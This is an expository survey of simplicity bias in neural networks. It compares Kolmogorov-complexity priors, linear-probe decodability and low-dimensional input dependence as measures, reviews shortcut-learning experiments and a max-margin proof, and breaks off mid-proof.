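# Simplicity bias in neural networks: three ways to measure it and why they tend to agree

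## What is measured when a network is said to prefer simple functions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the input is a list x of d numbers, and the output is f(x) = ⟨a, φ(Wx + b)⟩. The network multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry. It then multiplies each result by its coefficient in a and adds up the products. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of φ are the layer's activations. Deeper networks have several such layers before the final sum. With two classes, labelled −1 and +1, the sign of f(x) is the prediction.

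Training begins with initialisation, a random draw of all the weights. A loss function then measures the network's error on labelled examples. For two classes, a common choice is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is small when f(x) has the same sign as the label y and is far from zero. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form in practice, estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

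The training examples do not determine what the network computes on other inputs. For example, there are 128 possible inputs of seven binary digits and 2¹²⁸ ways to label them all with 0 or 1, so a training set that labels 64 of them still leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit it perfectly. Large networks can also learn functions that fit the training data but are useless on new inputs. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) recounts an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Networks memorised the random labels in not much more time than they took to learn the true ones. Yet networks trained on true labels usually do well on new images, so something besides the fit to the data must favour some functions over others.

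Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network to end up with a simple function among those that fit the training data. This definition is incomplete without a way to measure "simple". Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven notions of simplicity in use and finds no consensus among them. According to *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), it remains hard to define a measure that works across tasks and architectures, can be computed for large trained models, and can also serve as a training objective.

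### Features, predictivity and reliance

Much of the research is about simple features rather than simple functions. A feature is a property of the input, such as colour or shape, that helps to predict the label. Formally, it is a function that turns an input into a single number. Its predictivity is the fraction of the training data for which the feature, used alone, gives the right label. With two equally common classes, a predictivity of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the task is to tell white swans from bears, colour has high predictivity and fails only on polar bears, while shape could be right almost every time.

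A feature's predictivity is a property of the data. A trained network's reliance on a feature is how much the network's output changes when an experimenter makes that feature uninformative and leaves the others unchanged. A network can classify the swans and bears almost perfectly without relying on shape at all.

Some reliance on a weaker feature may be appropriate, because when two features are correlated but each carries some information of its own, the statistically best classifier uses both. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore subtract the optimal classifier's reliance from the network's and call only the remainder a bias. They use a slightly different score for reliance, which compares how closely the network's decisions follow each of two features over a grid of test points. Any version of the score needs a baseline, because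 high reliance on colour is not evidence of simplicity bias if colour is the best predictor in the data.

### Scoring a feature, a model or a function

Linear decodability measures how accurately a linear classifier, called a linear probe, can read a feature from a network's activations. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze a network, recorded one layer's activations for a set of images, and trained a probe to read colour, shape or texture from them. The probe's accuracy always depends on the representation. In an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, accuracy for all of these features decreased over the last layers. Calling colour "simple" in this sense therefore has a definite meaning only if we specify the layer and whether the network has had any training.

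The score is meant to predict which feature a network will use. When two features each determined the label completely, Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was easier to decode from the trained network than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in the untrained network. This result shows what the trained network represents, but not necessarily what it uses, because a probe may decode a feature that does not affect the network's output.

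Low-dimensional input dependence is a property of a trained model on a particular distribution of data, so the same weights may give a different result on other data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define it as an output that depends on only a few directions of the input space, although the discarded directions would also allow accurate classification. It measures how much of the input the network uses. They chose this definition partly because they considered "feature" too vague, and it also has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to list a photograph's features beforehand.

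Kolmogorov complexity, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function f. It depends on neither data nor a network, so measuring a network's preference for simple functions also requires the prior P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. If functions with small K(f) have large P(f), the network favours simple functions before it is trained on any data. K(f) is uncomputable, so experiments have to use substitutes.

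Evidence from one measure does not automatically apply to another. We cannot predict from a prior that favours short programs whether a given image classifier will rely on colour or shape. Likewise, even if a probe can read colour perfectly from an untrained layer, we do not know whether the network will learn to ignore shape or combine the two. Many papers nonetheless cite all of this work together as support for "simplicity bias", and the two lines of research they most naturally cite had different starting points.

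### Random weights

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied untrained networks. Their main test case had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. They drew its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each labelling of the 128 possible inputs came up. The frequencies spread over as many orders of magnitude as the sample size could reveal. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and a repeat would be practically impossible. The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, a computable stand-in for K(f) based on how many distinct pieces a compression algorithm needs to write out the function's outputs. Different distributions for the random weights gave nearly the same curve.

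Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded from these counts and a theoretical bound on P(f) that the map from weights to functions is heavily biased, and that this bias is the main reason deep networks generalise. The conclusion also requires real-world target functions to be structured. On the seven-bit task, test error rose with the LZ complexity of the target function.

The step from random weights to trained ones is weaker. It requires SGD to sample roughly evenly from the weights that fit the training data, so that a function's share of those weights determines its chance of being found. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked this on the small network with two variants of SGD, because plain SGD did not reach zero training error on the task. The frequencies with which functions were found were close to those from an approximation to random sampling, with some scatter. They called this promising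 and left the question open.

### Linear and slab coordinates

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied trained networks and built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a k-slab coordinate, the two classes occupy k alternating bands, so separating them takes k − 1 thresholds. Shah and colleagues rank features by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone, which is one for the linear coordinate and four for a 5-slab.

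The basic synthetic dataset has 50 coordinates, of which one is linear and the other 49 are 5-slabs. Any one coordinate is enough to classify every example correctly. A second dataset has one 5-slab coordinate, and the rest are 7-slabs. The image dataset stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with an automobile and a one with a truck. The digit is the simple feature, and the photograph is the complex one.

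The randomisation test measures which features a network relies on. Shah and colleagues test a coordinate, or one half of the stacked image, by replacing its value in each test example with the value from a randomly chosen example of either class, leaving everything else unchanged. The randomised part still looks normal but no longer carries any information about the label. They then recompute the network's accuracy and its AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If the AUC falls to 0.5 when the simple feature is randomised, and stays at 1.0 when all the other features are randomised together, the network relies on the simple feature alone.

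Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the synthetic data, and four standard image classifiers on the stacked images, all relied on the simplest feature. Their AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52 when that feature was randomised, and 1.00 when all the others were. Their raw outputs also barely changed when the complex features changed. One wide network ignored the slab coordinates even when there were 249 of them and only one linear coordinate.

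The networks were able to learn the more complex features. Without the linear coordinate, the same networks reached 100% accuracy from the slabs with the same number of examples. GoogLeNet, one of the four image classifiers, got 95.4% on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues also analysed a stylised dataset with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and otherwise pure noise. They proved that gradient descent on a one-hidden-layer network gives the linear coordinate much larger weights than the slab, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

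In a further experiment, the simple feature was less predictive than the complex ones. The linear coordinate was noisy for a tenth of the examples and could predict the label with only 95% accuracy, compared with 100% for each 7-slab coordinate. Six fully connected networks, each using the best of 180 combinations of training settings, reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test data, and randomising the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks trained on the slabs alone had reached about 100%. The bias therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points even on new examples from the training distribution.

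However, the starting weights affect which coordinates a network uses. When Shah and colleagues began with weights that already solved the slabs and then trained on data with a linear coordinate, the network still relied partly on the slabs. When all coordinates were equally simple, separately trained networks came to rely on different ones.

It is less certain how widely the result applies. Counting linear pieces works on the synthetic coordinates, but in the stacked images, digits are ranked as simpler than photographs by analogy, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings are relevant more widely. The datasets also cannot show which kind of simplicity the networks prefer, because all three measures would rank the linear coordinate as the simplest. It is the only coordinate that a linear probe on the raw input can read perfectly, a network that uses nothing else depends on a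 single input direction, and a program that checks one threshold is shorter than one that checks four.

### The same bias, credited and blamed

Valle Pérez and colleagues credit simplicity bias with good generalisation, while Shah and colleagues blame it for reliance on shortcuts, which are easy features that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. For example, an image classifier that relies on texture, where people rely on shape, may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. Both groups can be right if the function we want is sometimes the simplest one that fits the training data and sometimes not. Judging whether the bias helps or hurts then requires ranking the competing functions correctly by simplicity, which depends on how simplicity is measured.

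The features a network prefers also depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats the learner as if it minimized a total number of bits, made up of a fixed number for the complexity of its model and more for each example that the model predicts badly. With few examples, the learner uses a simple shortcut. With more, a better feature reduces the prediction errors enough to make up for its added complexity. With still more, the same may be true of an elaborate cue that identifies where the data came from and fails in a new setting. On this account, whether the bias is harmful or protective depends on the size of the dataset. In the paper's experiments on modified digit images, the features that networks used changed with dataset size as the theory predicted.

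Some preferences look like simplicity bias by only one measure. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, another standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network favoured the larger object's colour, even when that colour was less predictive of the label. Enlarging the circle hardly changes the length of a program that reads its colour, so K(f) gives little reason to expect this preference.

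The choice of measure can determine whether an investigator sees any change at all. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) smoothed the activation function of one model from CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. They did this in steps, which should strengthen the model's simplicity bias. An existing measure, based on how much the output varies along a path between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout. Their own measure, sensitivity to coarse detail divided by sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. I would not take this as proof that the new measure is the right one, because the evidence for its validity is this same response to smoothing.

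Chang and colleagues also found that models with a stronger simplicity bias by this ratio did better on images from unfamiliar conditions, while more complex models better withstood direct adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to flip the prediction).

Paren expects the competing measures to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions, because each reflects how much information it takes to describe the function. This is plausible, but Paren gives no measurement of the correlation.

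## Measuring how easily a linear probe reads a feature

A linear probe can rank features by simplicity in an untrained network. If this ranking predicts which feature the network will rely on after training, one test at initialisation, which takes little compute, can replace many training runs. Hermann and Lampinen suggest using the probe this way. The prediction held in a small artificial task where they measured reliance directly, but the evidence from images is less direct.

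### From images to a score

The features in the data must vary independently. If most red objects were also round, a probe trained to read shape could score well by reading colour. Hermann and Lampinen made their 100,000 Trifeature images by drawing every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours 100 times, at random positions and angles.

The experimenter then draws the network's weights at random, freezes them and chooses a layer. That layer's output for each image x is a list of activations h(x). In AlexNet, Hermann and Lampinen probed the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers that follow it. In ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier, they probed the last convolutional output before and after the network averages it over positions in the image.

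The probe is a logistic regression with a weight vector uₖ and a constant cₖ for each of the feature's K possible values. It computes the scores sₖ = ⟨uₖ, h(x)⟩ + cₖ and turns them into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Training changes only the uₖ and cₖ, to minimize the average −log p of the correct value. Linear decodability is the fraction of held-out images for which the probe gives the correct value the highest probability. Hermann and Lampinen tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each probe and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. The best of 36 scores tends to be slightly too high, so accuracy on a third set of images would be a better measure in a repeat of the experiment.

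A probe's score should be compared with two baselines. The first is chance, which is 1/K, or 14.3% for the seven values of each Trifeature property. The second is the score of a probe trained on the raw pixels, which shows how much the network's layers contributed. For some features, the pixels alone may be enough. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that in handwritten digits coloured red or green, the difference between the two colours accounts for 25% of the pixel variance. Hermann and Lampinen report no raw-pixel probe, so their image results do not show how much the random layers add to what a probe could already read from the pixels.

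The last step is to train the network on labels that both features predict, then measure how much it relies on each. For each feature, the experimenter builds a test set in which only that feature still predicts the label. Accuracy on this set shows how well the network can predict the label using that feature.

### Colour, shape and texture

In untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, Hermann and Lampinen's linear probes decoded colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. This order held at every AlexNet layer they probed. Accuracy for colour reached 100% at AlexNet's last convolutional layer and in ResNet-50.

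Their second dataset, Navon, has no colour feature. Each image shows a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. A probe on untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer read both letters with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. In ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% before the averaging step.

Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to classify one feature while the others were irrelevant. That feature became easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The irrelevant features became harder to decode, but their decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

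They then made two features redundant. In one training set of 4,900 images, shape and colour always went together (every triangle might be red, for example), so either feature alone gave the label. After training, a probe could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet. It read shape much less well, and at two of the three layers less well than before training. When shape and texture were redundant, the probe read shape more easily than texture, and at the last convolutional layer it read texture less well than before training. ResNet-50 showed the same order of colour, then shape, then texture, which is also the order before training.

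This is weaker support for the prediction than it may seem. Hermann and Lampinen never paired colour with texture, so the full order is inferred from two comparisons, and a ranking chosen at random would get both right one time in six. They also did not measure how much the networks relied on each feature in any of the image experiments, so "preferred" here means only "easier to decode after training". The order does not carry over simply to photographs, since classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection tend to favour texture over shape.

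In a further experiment, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched the label only some of the time. After training, the second feature was generally no easier to decode than in the untrained network, and often harder. The strength of its correlation with the first feature made little difference until it matched the label 90% of the time, when it became slightly easier to decode than before training. A feature can therefore carry a good deal of information about the label without training making it easier to decode.

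### A linear feature against XOR

Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance in a task with 32-bit inputs. The first 16 bits carried a feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried an exclusive-or (XOR) feature, which is 1 when exactly one of two particular bits is 1. Neither bit alone is correlated with the XOR, so a logistic regression on the raw input gains nothing from weighting either one. A network first has to combine the two bits in a hidden layer.

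The network was small and fully connected, and it was trained on 256 examples. The XOR feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the linear feature's ranged from 0.5 to 1. When the linear feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on XOR. As the linear feature became more predictive, the network relied on it more and on XOR less. At a predictivity of 0.8, the network already preferred the linear feature, though XOR was still more predictive.

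Probes on the untrained network's last hidden layer read the linear feature with about 75% accuracy and the XOR feature at chance, so their results would have predicted the direction of this bias. In networks trained with the linear feature at 0.65, accuracy based on that feature rose early, then declined as the network learned XOR, but stayed above chance. At the end of training, accuracy based on XOR alone was still below 80%.

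This result is the paper's most direct link between untrained decodability and reliance, and it agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks relied on a noisy linear coordinate over perfectly predictive slabs. But it compares only two features, which differ in almost every respect that could make one simpler than the other. The training set is also very small. If Marty and colleagues are right that more data can make a complex but more predictive feature worth learning, the preference at 0.8 might disappear with a few thousand examples.

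### Probing after training

The trained network is the one whose behaviour we want to explain, but a probe can also decode features that the network ignores, because training does not remove all of them. In the 32-bit task, Hermann and Lampinen could decode the linear feature fairly accurately from the last hidden layer even when it had no relation to the label. They could decode XOR reliably only from networks that relied on it, and probes with a hidden layer of their own did little better. High decodability after training is therefore better evidence that the network uses a feature if the network has to construct it than if it is already present in the input.

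A comparison with the untrained network helps separate the two cases. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks whose task required one of five sums. Training raised a linear probe's accuracy on the required sum from 26–37% to 97–98% and lowered its accuracy on the other four from 24–37% to 5–10%. A probe with one hidden layer still read the unneeded sums about 38% of the time, down from 60%, so some of the information remained despite the low linear scores.

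Sometimes a linear probe scores almost the same on a trained network as on an untrained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied the same linear probes to a trained molecule-generating network and to an untrained copy. The scores for drug-likeness were 0.586 and 0.581, respectively. Only the trained network could generate high-reward molecules that chemists could synthesise, so training had changed something that these probes did not detect.

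A network may represent two features very unequally even when it uses both equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of a 32-bit input through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit. The hard feature was whether four other bits contained an odd number of 1s. The networks learned both features perfectly.

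To compare the representations, Lampinen and colleagues reversed the usual direction of the probe and predicted the activations from the feature. If h(x) is the activation vector with its average subtracted, and Wf(x) is the best linear prediction of it from the feature's value, the share of variance that the feature explains is

R² = 1 − E‖h(x) − Wf(x)‖² / E‖h(x)‖².

In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one, and its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions.

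Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so some of it came from the order of learning, but the easy feature still dominated. Complex features can also be spread over more patterns of activation, because there are more ways to compute them. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and counted every pattern of the four relevant bits as part of that feature.

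Treating explained variance as a measure of importance would wrongly suggest that the network mostly does the easy task. Probe accuracy would not correct this mistake, because each output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so a linear probe could read both features perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues resolved the question by changing the activations directly. Moving them along one feature's direction flipped the network's answers for that feature without changing its other answers. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because it accounted for less of the variance.

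Unequal representation affects what a later model learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers favoured the easy feature, and this preference was stronger when both features were more predictive.

The bias towards easy features is not universal. When ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets were trained to identify colour, texture and shape together, both learned colour fastest. The ordinary networks also represented colour most strongly, but the ResNets represented shape most strongly. The ResNet result reversed when the images contained three objects and each basic feature had only two values.

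Other experiments confirm that how accurately a probe reads a feature doesn't always match how much the network uses it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, to count objects. They then swapped the activations for particular patches between pairs of images to see which ones affected the model's count. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for object patches had a strong effect, although a linear probe read the count from them poorly. In the final layer, the probe read the count accurately from the object patches, but swapping their activations had no effect.

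### Choices that change the score

A decodability score depends on several choices about the probe and the network, and readers cannot interpret the score unless the paper reports those choices.

**Layer and width.** *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) points out that when each layer receives only the previous layer's output, later layers cannot contain information that earlier ones lack. A probe of unlimited power could therefore read any feature at least as well from an earlier layer. We can learn about the form of the information from differences between layers only because the probe is restricted. These differences also depend on how many units each layer has. For the Trifeature task, Hermann and Lampinen narrowed AlexNet's fully connected layers to 29 units each, while the last convolutional layer supplies thousands of activations. This may explain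 some of the drop in accuracy they found across those layers.

Random layers can also compute new features if they are wide enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random layer makes the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable. The error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the number of units roughly halves it. A feature may therefore look simpler in a wider untrained layer.

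A powerful probe may compute the feature itself instead of finding it in the activations. Ivanova and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and Liang in which overly expressive probes memorised random labels. A control task tests for this. With the Trifeature images, an experimenter could give each combination of colour, shape and texture an arbitrary class, train the same kind of probe to predict it, and test the probe on new pictures of the same combinations. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary classes as on shape, its accuracy on shape is weak evidence about what the network represents. Using only linear probes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a linear probe on thousands of activations has thousands of weights for each class. Experimenters can also score a probe by code length, which counts both its accuracy and the data or effort it needs to reach that accuracy.

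**Ceiling effects.** If probes read two features with 100% accuracy, their accuracy can't show which feature is easier to read. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. A full probe on the model's activations identified which of two tasks a prompt contained with 100% accuracy at every layer. Probes limited to one random direction still averaged 82.5%, while a probe limited to the direction with the strongest measured effect on the model's behaviour reached only 54%, close to chance. When accuracy is at the ceiling, an experimenter has to make the test harder before comparing features, by adding noise to the images, giving the probe fewer training examples or allowing it fewer directions.

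**Regularisation.** A penalty on the probe's weights can change the result substantially. The reason is easiest to see for a probe that predicts a number by least squares. Take one direction v from the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another. Let σ² be the variance of the activations along v, cov their covariance with the feature, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. The probe gives v the weight

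w = cov / (σ² + λ/n).

Without a penalty, a probe can give an enormous weight to a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because fitting it divides a tiny accidental covariance by an even tinier variance. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained probes to read people's birth years from the language model Llama-2-7B, then replaced the activation along each probe's direction with its value for someone born in another decade. With the unpenalised probe, the replacement had almost no effect on the decade the model predicted. A probe with a well-chosen penalty fitted the birth years less accurately, but replacing the activation along its direction roughly halved the model's error relative to the new decade.

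Testing on held-out data exposed the bad birth-year probe, but it would not expose every bad probe. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested, the unpenalised probe predicted new examples better than the penalised one but still had almost no effect on the output. They tested least-squares probes but not logistic regression, which most studies of features use.

A fixed penalty also distorts comparisons between untrained and trained networks, because it weighs more heavily on activations with low variance, and untrained activations often have lower variance than trained ones. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the image model DINOv3 scored an R² of 0.41 for the positions of people in a scene. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised this to 0.66. The experimenter should therefore choose the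 penalty separately for each network and feature.

Experimenters can rarely make every feature in natural data independent of the others. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, offers a partial check on whether a probe reads the intended feature. The study changes the parts of the input that the feature depends on, then tests the original probe without retraining it. If accuracy collapses, the probe was probably reading something correlated with the feature.

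### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues use "availability" to mean whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity would justify. Ease of linear decoding is one source of availability, and their experiments show others.

They generate each example from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature zₛ and a core feature z꜀. For a label y of −1 or +1, each number follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yμ. The sign of the number predicts the label, and μ determines how often it is right, so a predictivity of 0.9 requires μ ≈ 1.28. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

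x = αₛwₛzₛ + α꜀w꜀z꜀,

where wₛ and w꜀ are random directions. The factors αₛ and α꜀ amplify the features without making them any more predictive. In other experiments, Hermann and colleagues passed a feature through random nonlinear layers first, which makes it harder to extract.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one series, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, against 0.9 for the core feature, but was amplified 64 times as much. The bias towards the shortcut was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with ReLU or tanh activations than in linear ones.

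A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gave a similar result. Under several simplifying assumptions, the linear network has no bias towards the more available feature, while the ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and predictivity, αμ. In the ReLU network, high availability can therefore make up for low predictivity, and vice versa.

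This is a problem for linear decodability as a measure of simplicity. Because wₛ and w꜀ point in different directions, an unpenalised linear probe on x can recover both features exactly, however much each is amplified. The probe therefore scores the features equally, even though the model relies on them to different degrees. Adding a penalty would favour the amplified feature, but the ranking would then depend partly on the penalty's strength.

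Backgrounds in photographs are naturally amplified because they usually cover more pixels than the object. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water behind them. They kept the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or removing its colour each reduced the errors. These experiments manipulated availability but did not probe for it, so we can't tell from them whether an untrained probe would have ranked the background above the bird.

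### Recent tests of the prediction

The closest recent test replaces the probe with a related quantity, the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, the kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. It measures how much a small training step on x changes the output for x′. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, score a feature by how well its labels align with this kernel. If g is the list of labels that the feature assigns to the examples, the score is

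A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K.

The score is high when g lies along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues. In the lazy regime, in which the hidden features stay near their initial values, the training error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. The network therefore learns high-scoring features first.

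The initial score uses the same activations as a linear probe on the last hidden layer. The gradient with respect to the final layer's weights is h(x), the activations that feed into that layer. Lim and colleagues started those weights at zero, which makes all the other gradients zero at first, so K(x, x′) begins as ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩. Unlike probe accuracy, the initial score is higher for features in high-variance directions, so it also depends on how much the network amplifies a feature.

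The shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, and the network's predictions matched the shortcut labels more closely. In a simpler task, most digit images of one class and few of the other had a small patch in the corner. Enlarging the patch raised this shortcut's score. These results fit the idea that a network relies on what its starting representation makes easy to learn.

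However, the ResNet-18 in the photograph experiments was pretrained, so its starting representation already reflected a great deal of learning. Lim and colleagues also found the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so the labels were bound to match those predictions. Only the higher kernel score is an independent finding. They add that the score may miss some shortcuts when a stronger one dominates the true label.

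A direct test would probe untrained networks for many pairs of features, train the networks on labels that both features predict, and count how often the trained networks rely more on the feature that was easier to decode. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this on images. For now, a high probe score on an untrained network is a reason to test whether the network relies on that feature after training, using the randomisation test or a similar intervention.

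## Measuring how few input directions a network uses

Morwani and colleagues apply the idea of the randomisation test to directions in the input space instead of named features. They look for a few directions that determine a trained network's output, then randomise the rest of the input.

A direction is a unit vector v with d entries, and the position of an input x along it is ⟨v, x⟩. One direction can combine many entries of the input. For example, a network that responds only to the average brightness of an image uses every pixel but only one direction.

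### Three conditions

Take k perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₖ. The projection P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ keeps the part of an input that lies along them. Its complement, P⊥ = I − P, keeps the rest, so x = Px + P⊥x. In the version of their paper published at the NeurIPS conference, Morwani and colleagues say that a network has low-dimensional input dependence if some P meets three conditions:

- Low rank: k is much smaller than d.
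- Mixing: for two random examples x⁽¹⁾ and x⁽²⁾, the network predicts the same class for Px⁽¹⁾ + P⊥x⁽²⁾ as for x⁽¹⁾, except with a small probability ε₁.
- Retraining: a new model that sees only P⊥x reaches an accuracy within a small ε₂ of the original network's.

Their earlier preprint had a stricter mixing condition, which required the whole output, not only the predicted class, to stay roughly the same.

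The retraining condition distinguishes a bias toward few input directions from a case where only those directions are useful. Suppose one of 50 coordinates predicts the label and the other 49 are noise. A network that uses only the predictive coordinate meets the low-rank and mixing conditions, but the other coordinates contain nothing useful. If the other 49 coordinates are instead Shah and colleagues' slabs, a new network can learn the task from the slabs alone, so the first network has left out usable information.

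Even a network that meets all three conditions may be using the data as well as possible. Suppose the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The first coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean 2y and standard deviation 1, the second follows one with mean 6y and standard deviation 3, and 98 more coordinates are noise. All the coordinates are independent within each class. The best possible classifier takes the sign of 3x₁ + x₂, so it uses one direction out of 100, and it is right 99.8% of the time. A new classifier given only the complement can take the sign of 3x₂ − x₁ and be right 96.1% of the time. With ε₂ = 0.04, the optimal classifier therefore has low-dimensional input dependence. As with reliance, we need to know what the optimal classifier does before we call the result a bias.

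### The theorem for one hidden layer

Morwani and colleagues prove their main result for the independent features model, a family of datasets with the distribution

p(x, y) = r(y) · q₁(x₁ | y) · q₂(x₂ | y) ⋯ q_d(x_d | y).

Here r(y) is the share of examples with label y, and qᵢ is the distribution of coordinate i within that class. Within each class, the coordinates are independent.

The assumed data have one linear coordinate, x₁, which is at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones, and its values reach both limits. There may be any number of other coordinates. No single threshold on any of them separates the classes, because each can be 0 for negative examples and either −1 or +1 for positive ones. At least one of them still separates the classes perfectly, but with a nonlinear boundary.

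The result also depends on how training begins. In the rich regime, the hidden features change substantially during training. Morwani and colleagues produce this regime by starting each hidden unit's weights and bias at a random point on a unit sphere, setting its output coefficient to −1 or +1, and dividing the network's output by the number of units, m. Each unit then contributes so little that its weights must change a lot for the network to fit the labels. In the lazy regime, the output coefficients are typically about 1/√m in size, and small coordinated changes across many units are enough to fit the labels.

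Chizat and Bach had already shown that when an infinitely wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network is trained in the rich regime, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches the maximum-margin classifier if it converges and some technical conditions hold. This is the network that makes the smallest value of y·f(x) in the data as large as possible, for a fixed size of weights.

Morwani and colleagues prove that when γ is at least 1, this classifier is unique and contains only two distinct hidden units. For γ = 1, it is

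f(x) = [φ(1 + x₁) − φ(1 − x₁)] / (4√2),

where φ is the ReLU. At x₁ = 0 the two terms cancel and the output is 0. At x₁ = 1 it is 2/(4√2) ≈ 0.354, and at x₁ = 3 it is 4/(4√2) ≈ 0.707. The coordinates x₂ to x_d do not appear in the formula, so replacing all of them leaves the output unchanged. The network meets the mixing condition exactly with k = 1, and a new model could still classify every example from the coordinates it ignores.

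The proof uses one difficult negative example, with x₁ = −γ and zeros elsewhere, and a set of difficult positive examples, with x₁ = γ and every combination of −1 and +1 elsewhere. Morwani and colleagues give the negative example half the total weight and spread the other half evenly over the positive ones. A classifier's smallest margin cannot exceed its weighted average margin on these examples. If a hidden unit puts weight on x₂ to x_d, those coordinates add a sum to its input that varies across the positive examples but averages to zero. The ReLU turns some of that variation into a higher average margin, but the unit's weights have a fixed total size, and using all of it on x₁ and the bias raises the average more.

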